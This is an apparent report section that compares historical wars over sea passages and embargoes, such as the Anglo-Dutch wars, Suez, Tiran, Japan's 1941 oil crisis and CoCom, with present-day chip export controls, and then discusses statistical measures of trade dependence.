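Leaders' fears about future access can be found in cabinet minutes, letters and the terms they demand when the fighting stops. Historians have studied such records for four conflicts in which a sea passage was at stake: the Anglo-Dutch wars of the seventeenth century, the Suez crisis of 1956, the war that followed Egypt's closure of the Straits of Tiran in 1967, and the attacks on tankers in the Persian Gulf in the 1980s. The records can show how much decision-makers valued a passage and how a dispute over it led to fighting, but not how often that happens, because few people write about straits that stayed open and peaceful.

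### The English Channel, 1652–1674

England and the Dutch Republic fought three naval wars in 22 years. The short route from Dutch ports to the Atlantic and the Mediterranean ran through the Channel, along the English coast. According to *Seventeenth-Century Anglo-Dutch Wars* (Groenveld, 2024), the Stuart kings claimed the sea as far as the opposite coasts, expected passing ships to salute, and tried to collect money from foreign fishermen. The Dutch replied that nobody owned the sea beyond coastal waters. The Dutch had a lot of trade at risk. *The political and ideological causes of the Anglo-Dutch wars* (Borus, 2024) describes how their ships took Baltic grain and timber to the Mediterranean and carried salt back for the northern fisheries. Dutch ships also sailed round the north of Scotland during the wars, but MaSS, a Dutch maritime heritage website, describes that route as much longer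 and exposed to bad weather.

During the English Civil War, Parliament banned trade with royalist ports, and its ships seized Dutch vessels suspected of breaking the bans. Groenveld counts 12 vessels seized in 1648, 22 in 1649, 50 in 1650, 126 in 1651 and 106 in the first half of 1652. In October 1651 Parliament passed the Navigation Act, which let foreign ships bring in only their own country's products. This hurt the Dutch most, since they made their living by carrying other people's goods.

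Under Copeland's theory, the dependent state should be the one tempted to fight when its access shrinks like this. The Dutch sent out a large fleet but otherwise tried hard to avoid war. The province of Holland pressed for an embassy to London, and Amsterdam arranged a temporary ban on merchant sailings to prevent new incidents from spoiling the talks. But the English, who controlled the passage, broke off the talks in May 1652, after the two fleets clashed near Dover over whether the Dutch had to lower their flag.

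In *Profit and Power*, Charles Wilson offers a reason why England's stronger position might have made it more warlike. The English believed that they were economically behind the Dutch, but that their geography let them wreck Dutch seaborne trade in a naval war. A state that holds a chokepoint can therefore be tempted into war if it is losing the commercial competition and thinks it can win quickly. Jonathan Israel, in *Competing Cousins*, also argues that the wars were essentially about shipping and trade.

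In *Protestantism and Patriotism* (1996), the historian Steven Pincus rejected the view that the Anglo-Dutch wars were fought over trade. According to Worden's review of the book, *Conviction on the High Seas*, Pincus argues that English merchants mostly suffered from the wars and had little reason to want them. In Pincus's account, the English republic feared the House of Orange, the leading Dutch noble family, because it had married into the exiled Stuarts. When Oliver Cromwell made peace in 1654, he insisted on keeping the House of Orange out of power. Worden finds Pincus "more than half-right" but thinks the Navigation Act is hard to explain without economics.

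It matters who wanted that Act, and historians disagree. Borus attributes it to Puritan politicians angry that the Dutch had rebuffed a political union, whereas Groenveld says a group of newly rich London merchants and their friends prepared it. It seems safest to accept Groenveld's overall conclusion that religious, dynastic and maritime quarrels had built up for a decade, that trade became prominent only in the last months, and that Parliament's wish to rule the sea mattered just as much.

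Historians used to agree more about the second war (1665–67), which Sir George Clark called purely commercial. But *Anglican Royalism and the origins of the Second Anglo-Dutch War* reports J. R. Jones's judgement that the court, not the merchants of the City of London, brought it about. Borus adds that the House of Commons set up a committee in 1664 to collect complaints of Dutch obstruction, clearly to find grounds for war. That looks more like a search for a pretext than a response to a blockage. Charles II cited disputes over colonies and salutes at sea as grounds for the third war (1672–74), but he had already secretly agreed with Louis XIV of France to attack.

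Once the fighting had started, the English and the Dutch each blocked the other's trade routes. Infoplease's *Dutch Wars* records that a Dutch treaty with Denmark closed the Baltic to English trade in January 1653, and that the English blockaded the Dutch coast after a victory that June. Each side's ability to cut off something the other needed did not prevent the war. However, the English may not have expected the Danish treaty, in which case it could hardly have deterred them.

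### Suez, 1956

The Suez Canal was Egyptian territory, but a company with mainly British and French shareholders ran it under a concession due to expire in 1968. On 26 July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the company, a week after the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for a dam at Aswan. About two-thirds of Western Europe's oil came through the canal.

Nasser had not blocked that oil. Egypt promised to compensate the shareholders and kept the canal open through the summer, even after most of the foreign pilots walked out in September, though it still barred Israeli ships, as it had for years. Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, feared that Nasser could later use the canal to cut off Britain's oil. Britain, France and Israel secretly agreed that Israel would attack Egypt and that Britain and France would then intervene, pretending to separate the armies.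 Israel attacked on 29 October.

There is a good case that control of the Suez Canal caused the 1956 war, because Eden's government began planning for force within days of the nationalisation. There is also a good case that the canal was a pretext, because France and Israel had other reasons to fight. France wanted to punish Nasser for helping the rebels in Algeria, and Israel wanted to stop cross-border raids and strike before Egypt had learned to use its new weapons from the Soviet bloc. The minutes of the British cabinet's Egypt Committee for 30 July 1956 support both explanations, since they list international control of the canal as the ultimate purpose and the fall of Nasser's government as the immediate one. The canal mattered to the British, but they faced a commitment problem because they did not trust any arrangement for running it while Nasser remained in power.

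The attack caused the closure it was meant to prevent. Egypt sank ships in the canal, which stayed shut until the following spring, and Britain rationed petrol. British and French troops had captured the northern end of the canal within two days, but they could not counter American control of money and oil. The United States refused Britain emergency oil and support for the pound until it agreed to withdraw.

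### The Straits of Tiran, 1967

Ships from Eilat, Israel's only Red Sea port, must pass through the Straits of Tiran, between the Sinai peninsula and Saudi Arabia. Egypt held the Sinai shore and had closed the straits to Israel before 1956. Israel captured that shore in the 1956 Suez war and gave it back in 1957, warning that it would treat another closure as grounds for self-defence. UN peacekeepers moved in. In May 1967 Egypt's president, Nasser, sent his army into Sinai, demanded that the peacekeepers leave, and announced that the straits were closed to Israeli ships and to strategic cargo bound for Israel. Israel attacked Egypt on 5 June.

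Most of Israel's trade went through its Mediterranean ports, so the closure affected only a small part of it. The important exception was oil, most of which came from Iran through Eilat. But the war began only two weeks after the closure was announced, too soon for a shortage to do much damage, and tankers could have sailed around Africa to the Mediterranean coast. The immediate loss of trade is therefore a weak explanation for the attack.

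Those who treat the closure of the Straits of Tiran as the cause of the war point to Israel's warning of 1957. President Lyndon Johnson said after the war that no single act had done more to cause it than the closure. Others treat the closure as a trigger. Michael Oren's *Six Days of War* (2002) describes a chain of moves and misjudgements that neither side had planned, in which Egypt's troops in Sinai and its new alliance with Jordan also alarmed Israel. Menachem Begin, who had joined the Israeli cabinet just before the war, said in 1982 that the troop concentrations did not prove Nasser was about to attack, and that Israel had decided to attack him.

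Reading the closure as a trigger for war fits the small amount of trade better. Israel had publicly said it would fight over this closure, so tolerating it would have cast doubt on its other threats. Closing a passage of modest economic value can start a war once a government has staked its reputation on keeping it open. Johnson tried to organise an international naval force to escort ships through the straits, but very few countries were willing to join.

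### Eight years without the Suez Canal

Egypt closed the Suez Canal on the first day of the 1967 war. When the fighting stopped, the canal was the ceasefire line, with an army on each bank, and it stayed shut until 5 June 1975. Feyrer (2009), in *Distance, Trade, and Income*, used the closure as a natural experiment because it was unrelated to most countries' own politics and almost nobody had expected it. Fifteen cargo ships were still in the canal when it closed, although a transit takes less than a day.

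Feyrer calculated the shortest sea route between each pair of countries with and without the Suez Canal, then compared the same pair's trade before, during and after the closure. This comparison kept features that didn't change over the period, such as a shared language, from distorting the result. The closure left the shortest route unchanged for most pairs, since only about 10% of the trade in the sample had a shortest route through the canal. The average sea distance to trading partners, weighted by trade, rose by about 31% for Pakistan and India and 24% for Kenya, but only 3% for Britain and less than 1% for the United States.

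Trade took about three years to adjust fully. In the long run, a 10% longer route reduced trade by roughly 5%. On that estimate, India's trade would have fallen by about 13% and Britain's by less than 2%. Feyrer also found that a 10% fall in trade lowered income per head by about 2.5%, which would put India's loss of income at around 3%. A country can withstand a loss of that size, though it was painful and lasted for years.

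These averages leave out some of the most affected countries. Feyrer excluded oil exporters, whose trade patterns are unusual, along with the countries that had fought and their neighbours. For two of the excluded countries, Jordan and Sudan, distances increased two to three times as much as for the next most affected country.

India and Pakistan had the strongest economic reasons to want the Suez Canal open, and neither fought for it. Egypt and Israel fought across it in 1973, but Egypt wanted the Sinai back. The canal reopened as part of the settlement that followed.

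If a trade route closes but ships can take a longer one, the government has time to respond. Goods still arrive, and importers can absorb the extra cost or find nearer suppliers. Shipowners can also build bigger vessels, as the oil companies did with tankers too large for the Suez Canal. If there is no other route, the country lives off its stocks, and its leaders have to give in, find a substitute or use force before those stocks run out.

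### Tankers in the Persian Gulf

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, five days after Saddam Hussein renounced the treaty that divided the Shatt al-Arab, the river that gave Iraq its main outlet to the Gulf. The river was a real grievance, but it can't have been the only motive, because the Iraqi army also drove into Iran's main oil province, and Saddam feared that Iran's revolution would spread. The war stopped all shipping on the river.

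The attacks on tankers came later and had a different purpose. From 1984 Iraq regularly struck ships loading at Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal, to cut the income that paid for Iran's army. Iraq exported its oil through pipelines, so Iran had few Iraqi cargoes to hit in return and instead attacked ships trading with Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, which were financing Iraq. Control of the sea route was a means of fighting the war, which had started for other reasons.

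Iran could threaten the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf, but did not close it because its own oil had to leave the same way. This is one of the clearest historical cases of dependence restraining a belligerent, though it restrained only one kind of attack and did nothing to end the war. Oil kept flowing during the war because large tankers are hard to sink and higher insurance premiums did not keep shipowners away. The world also had so much spare oil that the price collapsed in 1986. The restraint did not last forever, as Wood describes the strait as closed in 2026.

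In 1987 the United States put its flag on eleven Kuwaiti tankers and escorted them with warships. One of the tankers in the first convoy hit a mine. In April 1988, after another mine had nearly sunk an American frigate, the US Navy destroyed Iranian oil platforms and sank several Iranian vessels in a single day. That July an American cruiser mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The escorts kept the route open but brought the United States into armed conflict with Iran.

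### What a way round is worth

*Systemic impacts of disruptions at maritime chokepoints* (Verschuur, Lumma and Hall, 2025) estimates how much trade is disrupted at 24 passages by eight hazards, from cyclones to war between states. For each combination, it multiplies the value of the trade by the yearly probability of a disruption, its length and the share of traffic it would stop. By this estimate, disruptions affect $192 billion of trade in an average year, or 0.77% of world trade. This is far less than the value of the goods that pass through. The Taiwan Strait alone carries about a fifth of seaborne trade by value.

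They then estimated that the disruptions would cost $10.7 billion a year in delays, longer voyages, insurance, tolls and lost trade. (Higher container freight rates add $3.4 billion according to their results section, but $7.6 billion according to their discussion section.) Dividing the loss by the value of the disrupted trade gives a rough cost per dollar disrupted.

| Passage | Way round | Trade disrupted per year | Economic loss per year | Loss per dollar disrupted |
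|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strait of Hormuz | None by sea | $1.9 billion | $0.4 billion | 21 cents |
| Bosporus | None by sea | $4.1 billion | $0.2 billion | 5 cents |
| Bab el-Mandeb | Over 5,000 km | $58.3 billion | $4.2 billion | 7 cents |
| Suez Canal | Over 5,000 km | $44.2 billion | $2.0 billion | 5 cents |
| Strait of Malacca | Under 5,000 km | $12.8 billion | $2.0 billion | 16 cents |
| Taiwan Strait | Under 5,000 km | $37.3 billion | $0.9 billion | 2 cents |

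*Source: Verschuur and colleagues; the last column is a division of their rounded figures.*

A dollar of trade held up at Hormuz costs about nine times as much as one held up in the Taiwan Strait. Costs tend to be higher where the detour is longer, but there are exceptions. Disruption at Malacca is expensive despite the short detour, because insurers charge ships that keep using the strait for the risk of piracy. Disruption at the Bosporus is cheap even though there is no detour, probably because the accidents and attacks that make up most of its risk would block it only briefly.

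The estimates rest on fairly rough assumptions, for example that a major terrorist attack near a passage stops a fifth of its traffic for ten days. They also treat war as one of the hazards, alongside drought and earthquakes, so they can't show whether dependence on a passage makes war more likely. The low figure for the Taiwan Strait covers only the cost of rerouting ships and leaves out the effects of a war that stopped the island's chip factories.

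The same study estimates that about 15% of seaborne trade by value now passes through the Dover Strait and that the expected disruption there is below $1 billion a year. The English and Dutch fleets met near the strait in 1652, but the states on its shores no longer fight over it, even though it is just as narrow and much trade depends on it. A history of wars over trade routes would leave out these peaceful centuries and so make narrow passages look more dangerous than they are. Statistical work on waterways can correct for this better than any choice of cases.

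### How a chip monopoly differs from a strait

Wood treats straits and chip factories as one kind of chokepoint. This works for tracing economic damage, but it hides differences that matter for war.

A state that captures the shore of a strait can use the passage almost at once. Israel took the Egyptian positions at Tiran in June 1967, and its ships could use the strait again. A defender can block a waterway, as Egypt did at Suez in 1956, but salvage crews cleared the canal within a few months. An army that occupied ASML's factory, by contrast, would still lack the engineers' cooperation and the company's foreign suppliers. If the lithography industry were wrecked, it could not ship machines until its specialists and suppliers returned.

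States can also use limited force to keep a sea route open, for example by sweeping mines and escorting tankers. To regain an export licence by force, a state would have to threaten the government that issues it, which means threatening a whole country instead of fighting over a stretch of water. This contrast has limits, because sea routes can also be hard to reopen. The Suez Canal stayed shut for eight years, and attacks by the Houthi movement in Yemen from 2023 sent a large share of Red Sea shipping round Africa. Even so, a state cut off from chips has no obvious equivalent of a convoy. It therefore has one less reason to use force on a small scale, but any force it did use might be aimed at something bigger.

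Export controls are also far more selective. Closing Hormuz in the 1980s would have hurt Iran itself and most oil importers, so Iran had a reason to hold back and the United States had a reason to help Kuwait. A government can block chip sales to one country while allowing them to all others. Its own firms lose some sales, but neutral buyers lose nothing and may get their orders sooner. The excluded state can therefore expect much less help from outsiders than Kuwait received. The closest parallel among the route cases is England's seizure of Dutch ships, which targeted one trading nation. England, which controlled the passage, also felt little need to stop.

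Lithography has no substitute, just as Hormuz has no alternative route, but a cutoff would leave states time to adjust, as the Suez closure did, because machines and chips already delivered keep working. A shortage that develops slowly can still give leaders a reason to rush into war. Britain had plenty of oil when Eden decided to attack in 1956, and Israel was not yet short of it in June 1967. Both governments acted on what they thought the closure of a route, or the power to close it, would mean later.

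## Historical cases: embargoes and denied supplies

A government can cut off a rival's supplies by forbidding its own firms to sell to it. Japan attacked the United States a little over four months after losing access to American oil, and critics of chip controls often cite the case as a warning. Supporters of the controls can point to the Soviet bloc, which spent more than forty years under a Western technology embargo and never went to war over it.

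### Sanctions and self-sufficiency in the 1930s

The Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War convinced many officials that the threat of losing trade could stop governments from attacking their neighbours. The Covenant of the League of Nations therefore required members to break off trade with an aggressor. *The Economic Weapon* (2022), by the historian Nicholas Mulder, describes how this threat worked on small states, leading Yugoslavia to pull its troops out of Albania in 1921 and Greece to withdraw from Bulgaria in 1925. It did not stop Italy from invading Ethiopia in October 1935. League members then stopped lending Italy money, buying its goods and selling it certain materials, but they kept selling it oil. Italian troops took the Ethiopian capital the following May, and the League lifted the sanctions in July.

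The sanctions also alarmed governments that feared the same treatment. Mussolini announced a programme of national self-sufficiency while the sanctions were still in force. German officials wanted an economy that could withstand a blockade, and Hitler's Four Year Plan of 1936 put large sums into synthetic fuel and rubber. But few countries have every raw material they need, so a government set on self-sufficiency had a reason to conquer territory that had what it lacked. Mulder argues that sanctions meant to prevent aggression gave some aggressors another reason to expand soon.

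This explains the timing better than the motive. Hitler wrote in the 1920s about conquering land in the east, a decade before the League acted against Italy.

Some Japanese army officers began to worry about blockades after Germany's defeat in 1918. Michael Barnhart's *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987) describes their attempt to build an economy that could sustain a long war without imports. In 1936 the army's programme became government policy. According to *Japan's Decision for War*, by the US Army historian Louis Morton, its aims included expanding into South-East Asia for bases and raw materials, peacefully if possible.

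Japan's attempt at self-sufficiency backfired when its 1937 invasion of China turned into a long war that used up the materials the planners wanted to save. In July 1941 the Cabinet Planning Board conceded in *Resources Necessary to be Mobilized for the Execution of War* that self-sufficiency had so far proved impossible because Japan had relied so heavily on trade with Britain and the United States. A programme to make liquid fuel from coal also failed, according to the magazine *Financial History* (2020).

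### Japan's road to the oil embargo

The United States restricted trade with Japan in steps. It supplied about 80% of Japan's oil imports, according to Defense Media Network's *The "Noose Around Japan's Neck"*. In January 1940 it ended its 1911 commercial treaty with Japan. That July it began requiring licences to export aviation fuel and the best scrap metal, though Japan could still buy fuel just below the octane limit, which its aircraft could use. In September, when Japanese troops entered northern Indochina, the United States announced a ban on all scrap exports to Japan. Japan signed its alliance with Germany and Italy the next day.

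Japan used the time to stockpile. In his *Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference* (1941), Teiichi Suzuki put the special purchases since late 1940 at 660 million yen. Japan also negotiated for oil from the Dutch East Indies, but the talks broke down in June 1941.

On 2 July a conference in the emperor's presence approved a further advance into Indochina and Thailand, even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina later that month, which brought the oilfields of the Indies within reach of their aircraft. On 26 July President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. According to Morton, he did so against the advice of Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the US Navy. Britain and the Dutch joined the freeze.

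Formally, this was a financial measure. Japan could no longer spend its dollars without an American licence, and Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, refused to grant any. The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy* reports that Roosevelt let the refusals stand, apparently because he feared looking like an appeaser. The Japanese archive JACAR dates the oil ban to 1 August, whereas *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*, a postwar history compiled by former Japanese officers, lists a ban on aviation fuel that day and an overall embargo on 17 August.

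The freeze surprised Japan's leaders. According to *Period of Tension*, the government and the military command had both put the chance of a complete economic break at 50 percent or less. They therefore took the step that led to the loss of their oil while they still thought the supply would probably continue. Trade expectations theory fits their decisions in the autumn better than this one.

### How long the oil would last

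Warshipsresearch's *Japanese naval oil storage on 27 June 1941* (2024) describes a dispatch from the American naval attaché in Tokyo, who collected estimates of Japan's oil reserves ranging from 6 to 10.8 million tons, against a yearly use of about 5 million tons of crude. Japanese officials had better information, but they counted different things.

| Who estimated, and when | What the estimate covered | How long the oil would last | Source |
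|---|---|---|---|
| US naval attaché, June 1941 | All stocks, at the current rate of use | Roughly one to two years (by division) | Warshipsresearch |
| Planning Board, July 1941 | Stocks not yet issued to the armed forces | 4 to 6 months for crude; 1 to 5 months for aviation fuel; 6 weeks for heavy oil | Cabinet Planning Board |
| Admiral Nagano, summer 1941 | The fleet, under war conditions | 18 months | Morton |
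| Suzuki, September 1941 | Liquid fuel, with strict limits on civilian use | Until June or July 1942 | Suzuki |

Whichever figure they believed, Japanese leaders could estimate when their oil would run out. On 6 September they met again before the emperor. Admiral Osami Nagano, the chief of the naval staff, argued that delay was dangerous. His *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference* (1941) gives two reasons: stocks of oil and other supplies were shrinking every day, and the United States was arming so quickly that by the second half of 1942 Japan would find it hard to oppose. Only the first reason came from the embargo. Nagano added that Japan must avoid any war it could, and that he was speaking on the assumption that this one had become unavoidable.

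Suzuki then said that if Japanese forces secured the key points in the south within three or four months, some oil would arrive after about six months, and Japan could make full use of the region after two years. If the six months ran from the first attack and war began in December, the first oil would arrive in June 1942, about when he expected the reserves to run out.

The conference decided to prepare for war and keep negotiating. JACAR's *The 6th Imperial Conference* gives the end of October as the target for completing preparations, and *Period of Tension* lists the minimum demands for the talks. The first was that Britain and the United States stop helping China, the second was that they stop reinforcing their bases in the region, and the third was that they restore trade with Japan.

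The order of those demands mattered in October. Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoye wanted to keep negotiating when he met four of his ministers on the 12th. The war minister, Hideki Tojo, said the main obstacle was the stationing of Japanese troops abroad. He said Japan could of course solve the problem by accepting the American demands, but he would not accept them. Konoye's cabinet resigned four days later, and Tojo became prime minister.

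Tojo's government reopened the question and considered waiting until March 1942 to go to war. The *Conclusions Reached After Study of "The Outline for the Execution of the Empire's National Policy"* (1941) record that March looked better diplomatically, because Germany would by then have tied down the Soviet Union and Britain, but that the planners thought waiting would make an offensive militarily impossible. Allied air strength in the region had grown by a little over 10% in two months, about 4,000 soldiers a month were reaching Malaya and the Philippines, and eleven new air bases there would be ready early in 1942. The planners concluded that war should begin in early December at the latest. None of these military reasons concerns oil, although the Planning Board studied supplies separately and that study has not survived.

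In November, Japan made a last limited offer to advance no further if the United States restored trade to its level before the freeze. Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, rejected the offer because it implied ending American aid to China. Japan's leaders chose war at the conference of 1 December, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on the 7th.

### Cause, trigger or failed deterrent

Copeland treats Japan's response to the embargo as a leading case for his theory. Some of Roosevelt's American critics went further, including Charles Tansill, who accused him in *Back Door to War* (1952) of provoking Japan to get into the war against Germany. The timing is the best evidence that the embargo caused the war. Morton shows that the Japanese army and navy had no joint plan for an offensive against several Western powers until mid-August 1941, about three weeks after the freeze.

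Robert Butow, a historian of Japan's decision to go to war, rejected the charge against Roosevelt in Prologue Magazine. He argued that the archives do not support it, and that Japan's high command had its own aims, including a strike to capture the resources of South-East Asia. Morton's history also contains plenty of evidence for this view. In December 1940 the army ordered three divisions to train for the tropics. By January 1941 Japanese pilots were photographing the coast of Malaya, officials were printing occupation money, and Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto had his staff planning an attack on Pearl Harbor. On this reading, the invasion of China had already made a wider war likely, and the embargo only triggered it. The argument's weakness is that armed forces often prepare for wars their governments never start.

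In *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, Record (2009) describes the embargo as a deterrent that failed. He calls Japanese aggression the root cause of the war, but he thinks Washington badly misjudged how Tokyo would react. Acheson was confident that no rational Japanese leader could expect a war with America to bring "anything but disaster for his country". In a 1941 memorandum, State Department officials judged Japan less likely than before to answer an oil embargo by attacking the Indies, because it would then be open to attack from every side. Record thinks the officials missed how bad the alternative to war looked from Tokyo. The United States wanted Japan to leave China and Indochina before trade resumed, which meant giving up its empire. Japan's ambassador in Washington, Kichisaburo Nomura, warned in September that economic pressure could give the Americans the results of a victorious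 war without fighting.

These accounts explain different decisions, so they conflict less than they seem to. The war in China explains why Washington cut off the oil and why the two sides could not agree on terms for restoring it. The cut-off explains why Japan felt it had to choose within months. "Trigger" is probably the fairest single word for the cut-off, provided it does not suggest that the war would have come anyway. In October the Japanese planners expected Germany to beat the Soviet Union. The Soviet counter-attack outside Moscow began on 5 December, two days before Pearl Harbor. If Japan could have waited until spring, its government would have seen that Germany might lose, and Konoye's side of the argument would have had a much better case.

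### CoCom, 1949–1994

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Its members, who included most of NATO and later Japan, met in Paris to agree on lists of goods they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. The lists covered computers, telecommunications equipment, advanced machine tools and other products with both civilian and military uses. CoCom never had a treaty, because some governments did not want to publicize what they were doing.

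In *Hard Then, Harder Now* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2025), Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from it for the present controls on China. They examine whether such controls work and say little about whether the controls lead to war, but each lesson bears on both questions.

The first lesson of the Cold War controls on exports to the Soviet Union is that the list of banned goods tends to grow. Civilian technology feeds into military power, so officials can always find another item worth banning. American presidents also used the controls to punish Soviet behaviour unrelated to the goods, such as the trial of a dissident. Members of Congress attacked any sale that seemed lenient towards the Soviet Union. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, they cited army trucks from a factory that had used Western equipment. In the 1980s the Defense Department insisted on controlling personal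 computers that anyone could buy in a shop. Under Copeland's theory, a growing list should make the target more dangerous, but the Soviet Union had never counted on much Western trade.

The second lesson is that the target obtains much of the technology anyway. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were working to steal it. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviets computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. During the détente of the 1970s, CoCom members requested thousands of exceptions each year. The US Defense Department estimated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s.

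The Soviet economy made poor use of the Western technology it obtained. Factory managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk new methods, and by the time engineers had copied a Western plant, the West had moved on. Lind and Mastanduno therefore blame the Soviet system more than CoCom for the technology gap. Philip Hanson, whose study of the subject they regard as authoritative, thought the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities. Lind and Mastanduno expect China to do much better than the Soviet Union did, since Chinese firms compete abroad and have been good at absorbing foreign technology.

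The leaks also weakened any Soviet motive for preventive war, because for a time they were narrowing the gap.

The third lesson is that embargoes can divide allies. When Poland imposed martial law in 1981, the United States put sanctions on the Soviet Union and then extended them to European firms supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the firms to honour their contracts. Margaret Thatcher, normally a close ally of President Reagan, said that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". Lind and Mastanduno judge that the sanctions hardly affected the Soviet Union. In 1941, by contrast, the British and Dutch joined the American freeze at once, so Japan could not turn to them for supplies. A target that can still buy from some members of a coalition will usually try to divide the coalition before considering war.

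Several things kept the superpowers from fighting each other directly during the Cold War, surely nuclear weapons most of all, so CoCom's record cannot show that technology embargoes are safe in general. It does show that a great power can live for decades with inferior access to advanced technology, though Soviet leaders had particular reasons to tolerate this. Their country produced its own oil and weapons, and trade with the Soviet bloc made up at most 10% of CoCom members' trade. When the technology gap began to worry Soviet leaders in the 1980s, they turned to economic reform and arms control. Brooks and William Wohlforth, another political scientist, have argued that isolation from international production was one of the pressures behind the Soviet retreat.

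In China's case, war led to the embargo, as in the gas dispute after Russia invaded Ukraine. Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea from late 1950, and CoCom's members created a separate committee for China only in 1952. For several years, they applied stricter rules to China than to the Soviet Union.

### How far the oil comparison holds for chips

Under an oil embargo, a navy with 18 months of fuel can sail normally for 18 months and then hardly at all. A chip embargo has no such deadline, because accelerators already delivered keep working, but the embargoed country can fall behind rivals that keep buying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries each have 100 units of computing power, and that the first can buy no more while the second doubles its total every year. After 18 months, the first still has about 100 units, minus some breakdowns, and the second has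 283. The first country's share of their combined computing power has fallen from half to about a quarter.

A chip embargo is much less frightening than running out of fuel, but it resembles Nagano's other reason for haste. American shipbuilding was making the Japanese fleet weaker by comparison, and the planners of October 1941 thought this alone was enough to rule out waiting until March. This arms race is a better parallel for chip controls than the oil embargo, which people usually have in mind when they make the comparison with 1941. It also suggests that a chip embargo could push a government towards war only if its leaders believed that a lead in computing would decide future wars, as Japan's leaders believed of ships and aircraft.

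A gradual decline leaves more time to reconsider. Forecasts about AI may turn out wrong, suppliers may quarrel or change their policies, and the target's own engineers may develop replacements. Some parts of the chip supply chain are more like oil, because losing them does damage sooner. Chipmaking machines need regular servicing, and the United States has pressed the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies' engineers from maintaining machines in China. A factory that loses its spare parts and software updates may start to fail long before its machines are obsolete.

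The 1941 freeze was also far broader than any chip control, because it stopped Japan from paying for any American goods, of which oil was the most urgent. Chip controls look more like the American restrictions of July 1940, which covered a few products of military value. Nvidia has designed chips for China to fall just within American limits, much as Japan bought fuel just under the octane limit. Japan responded to the narrow 1940 restrictions with stockpiling, diplomacy and expansion, and chose war with the United States only after the 1941 freeze.

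Conquest could supply oil, at least for a time. In August 1943 Japanese tankers were carrying about 1.75 million barrels a month home from the captured south, according to Financial History, or roughly 2.9 million tons a year. This was a little over half the rate at which Japan had been using crude in mid-1941. American submarines then attacked the shipping lanes, and by October 1944 the flow had fallen to 300,000 barrels a month. *Requirements for Air Ascendancy*, by American air planners, had predicted that Japan would get ample crude from the Indies but had little spare refining capacity at home. So even oil, the standard example of a resource worth seizing, was of limited use to a conqueror who could not protect the tankers and refineries, and a captured chip foundry would be even less useful.

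Whether the target can make the good itself matters at least as much. Japan's synthetic fuel programme had failed, so by September 1941 Suzuki could offer the conference only one source of oil large enough to replace American supplies, the Indies. China has a large electronics industry and years to improve it. This makes a desperate attack less likely than in Japan's case, but it also means the controls may achieve less.

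The terms for lifting an embargo could matter more than any of these physical differences. Tojo knew the terms for restoring Japan's oil supply and thought them worse than war. Chip controls have no single set of terms. Washington has sometimes presented them as a lasting limit on China's military that no concession would remove. At other times it has traded them away, as when it allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, reportedly in return for easier access to Chinese minerals. Lind and Mastanduno object that such bargains undermine the military purpose of the controls. The bargains probably do, but they also give Beijing a way to regain some access to chips without fighting, on terms far easier to accept than those Japan faced in 1941.

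## Statistical and comparative studies of trade, resources and war

Japan responded to an embargo by going to war and the Soviet Union did not, but two cases are too few to show which response is more common. Statistical studies compare thousands of pairs of states over several decades, including the many pairs that never came close to fighting. They lack the detail found in cabinet minutes, and their relevance to chips depends heavily on how researchers measure conflict and dependence.

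### Counting conflict and dependence

Most of these studies use the Correlates of War project's list of militarized interstate disputes, in which one government threatens, displays or uses force against another. The list grades each dispute from 1 (no militarized action) through 2 (a threat), 3 (a display of force) and 4 (use of force) to 5 (war). According to Wesseler's *The Ties that Bind* (2024), researchers usually count disputes at level 3 and above. Level 4 includes both a navy's seizure of a fishing boat and a bombing raid. The scale excludes economic coercion, so a dispute over a chip ban would enter the data only if a government also threatened, displayed or used military force.

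Other researchers study international crises, in which leaders see a serious threat, have little time to respond and think fighting has become more likely. Many crises end without fighting. Researchers can use disputes to test whether dependence prevents conflict from starting, and crises to test whether it prevents conflict from escalating.

Conflicts between countries are rare. Wesseler calculates that only about 0.45% of yearly observations of country pairs between 1950 and 2000 involved a conflict between the two, even on a definition much wider than war. So a few unusual cases can change a study's result.

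Dependence is harder to measure. The simplest method takes a partner's share of a country's imports, which treats a dollar of gas and a dollar of garden furniture alike. Wesseler instead estimates how far a country's real wages would fall if trade with one partner stopped. For a single product, his formula comes to

wages after the cut-off / wages before = (1 + M/R)^(−a/ε)

where M is what the country bought from the lost partner and R is what it still buys from everyone else, including its own producers. The exponent contains the product's weight in the economy (a), which includes its use in making other things, and the ease with which buyers switch suppliers (ε). The full measure multiplies this over all products. Suppose a partner supplied half of a product with a weight of 0.05. If switching is hard, with ε = 1, wages fall by 3.4%. With ε = 5 they fall by only 0.7%.

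Wesseler's estimates account for how easily a country can replace a trading partner, which changes how countries rank by dependence. In 2007 China supplied about 10% of Thailand's imports and 8% of Brazil's, but Wesseler estimates that losing Chinese trade would have cut Thai wages by more than 5% and Brazilian wages by about 1.2%. China's own wages depended most on Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United States and Germany, each of which contributed 1.3% to 4.1%.

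However, the formula works badly for a true monopoly. If the lost partner was the only source, R is zero and the formula reduces wages to zero too, which is absurd for most products. This rarely arises in practice because Wesseler's 260 product groups are so broad that an EUV machine is counted with other industrial machinery, which also hides the chokepoint.

### Whether trade keeps the peace

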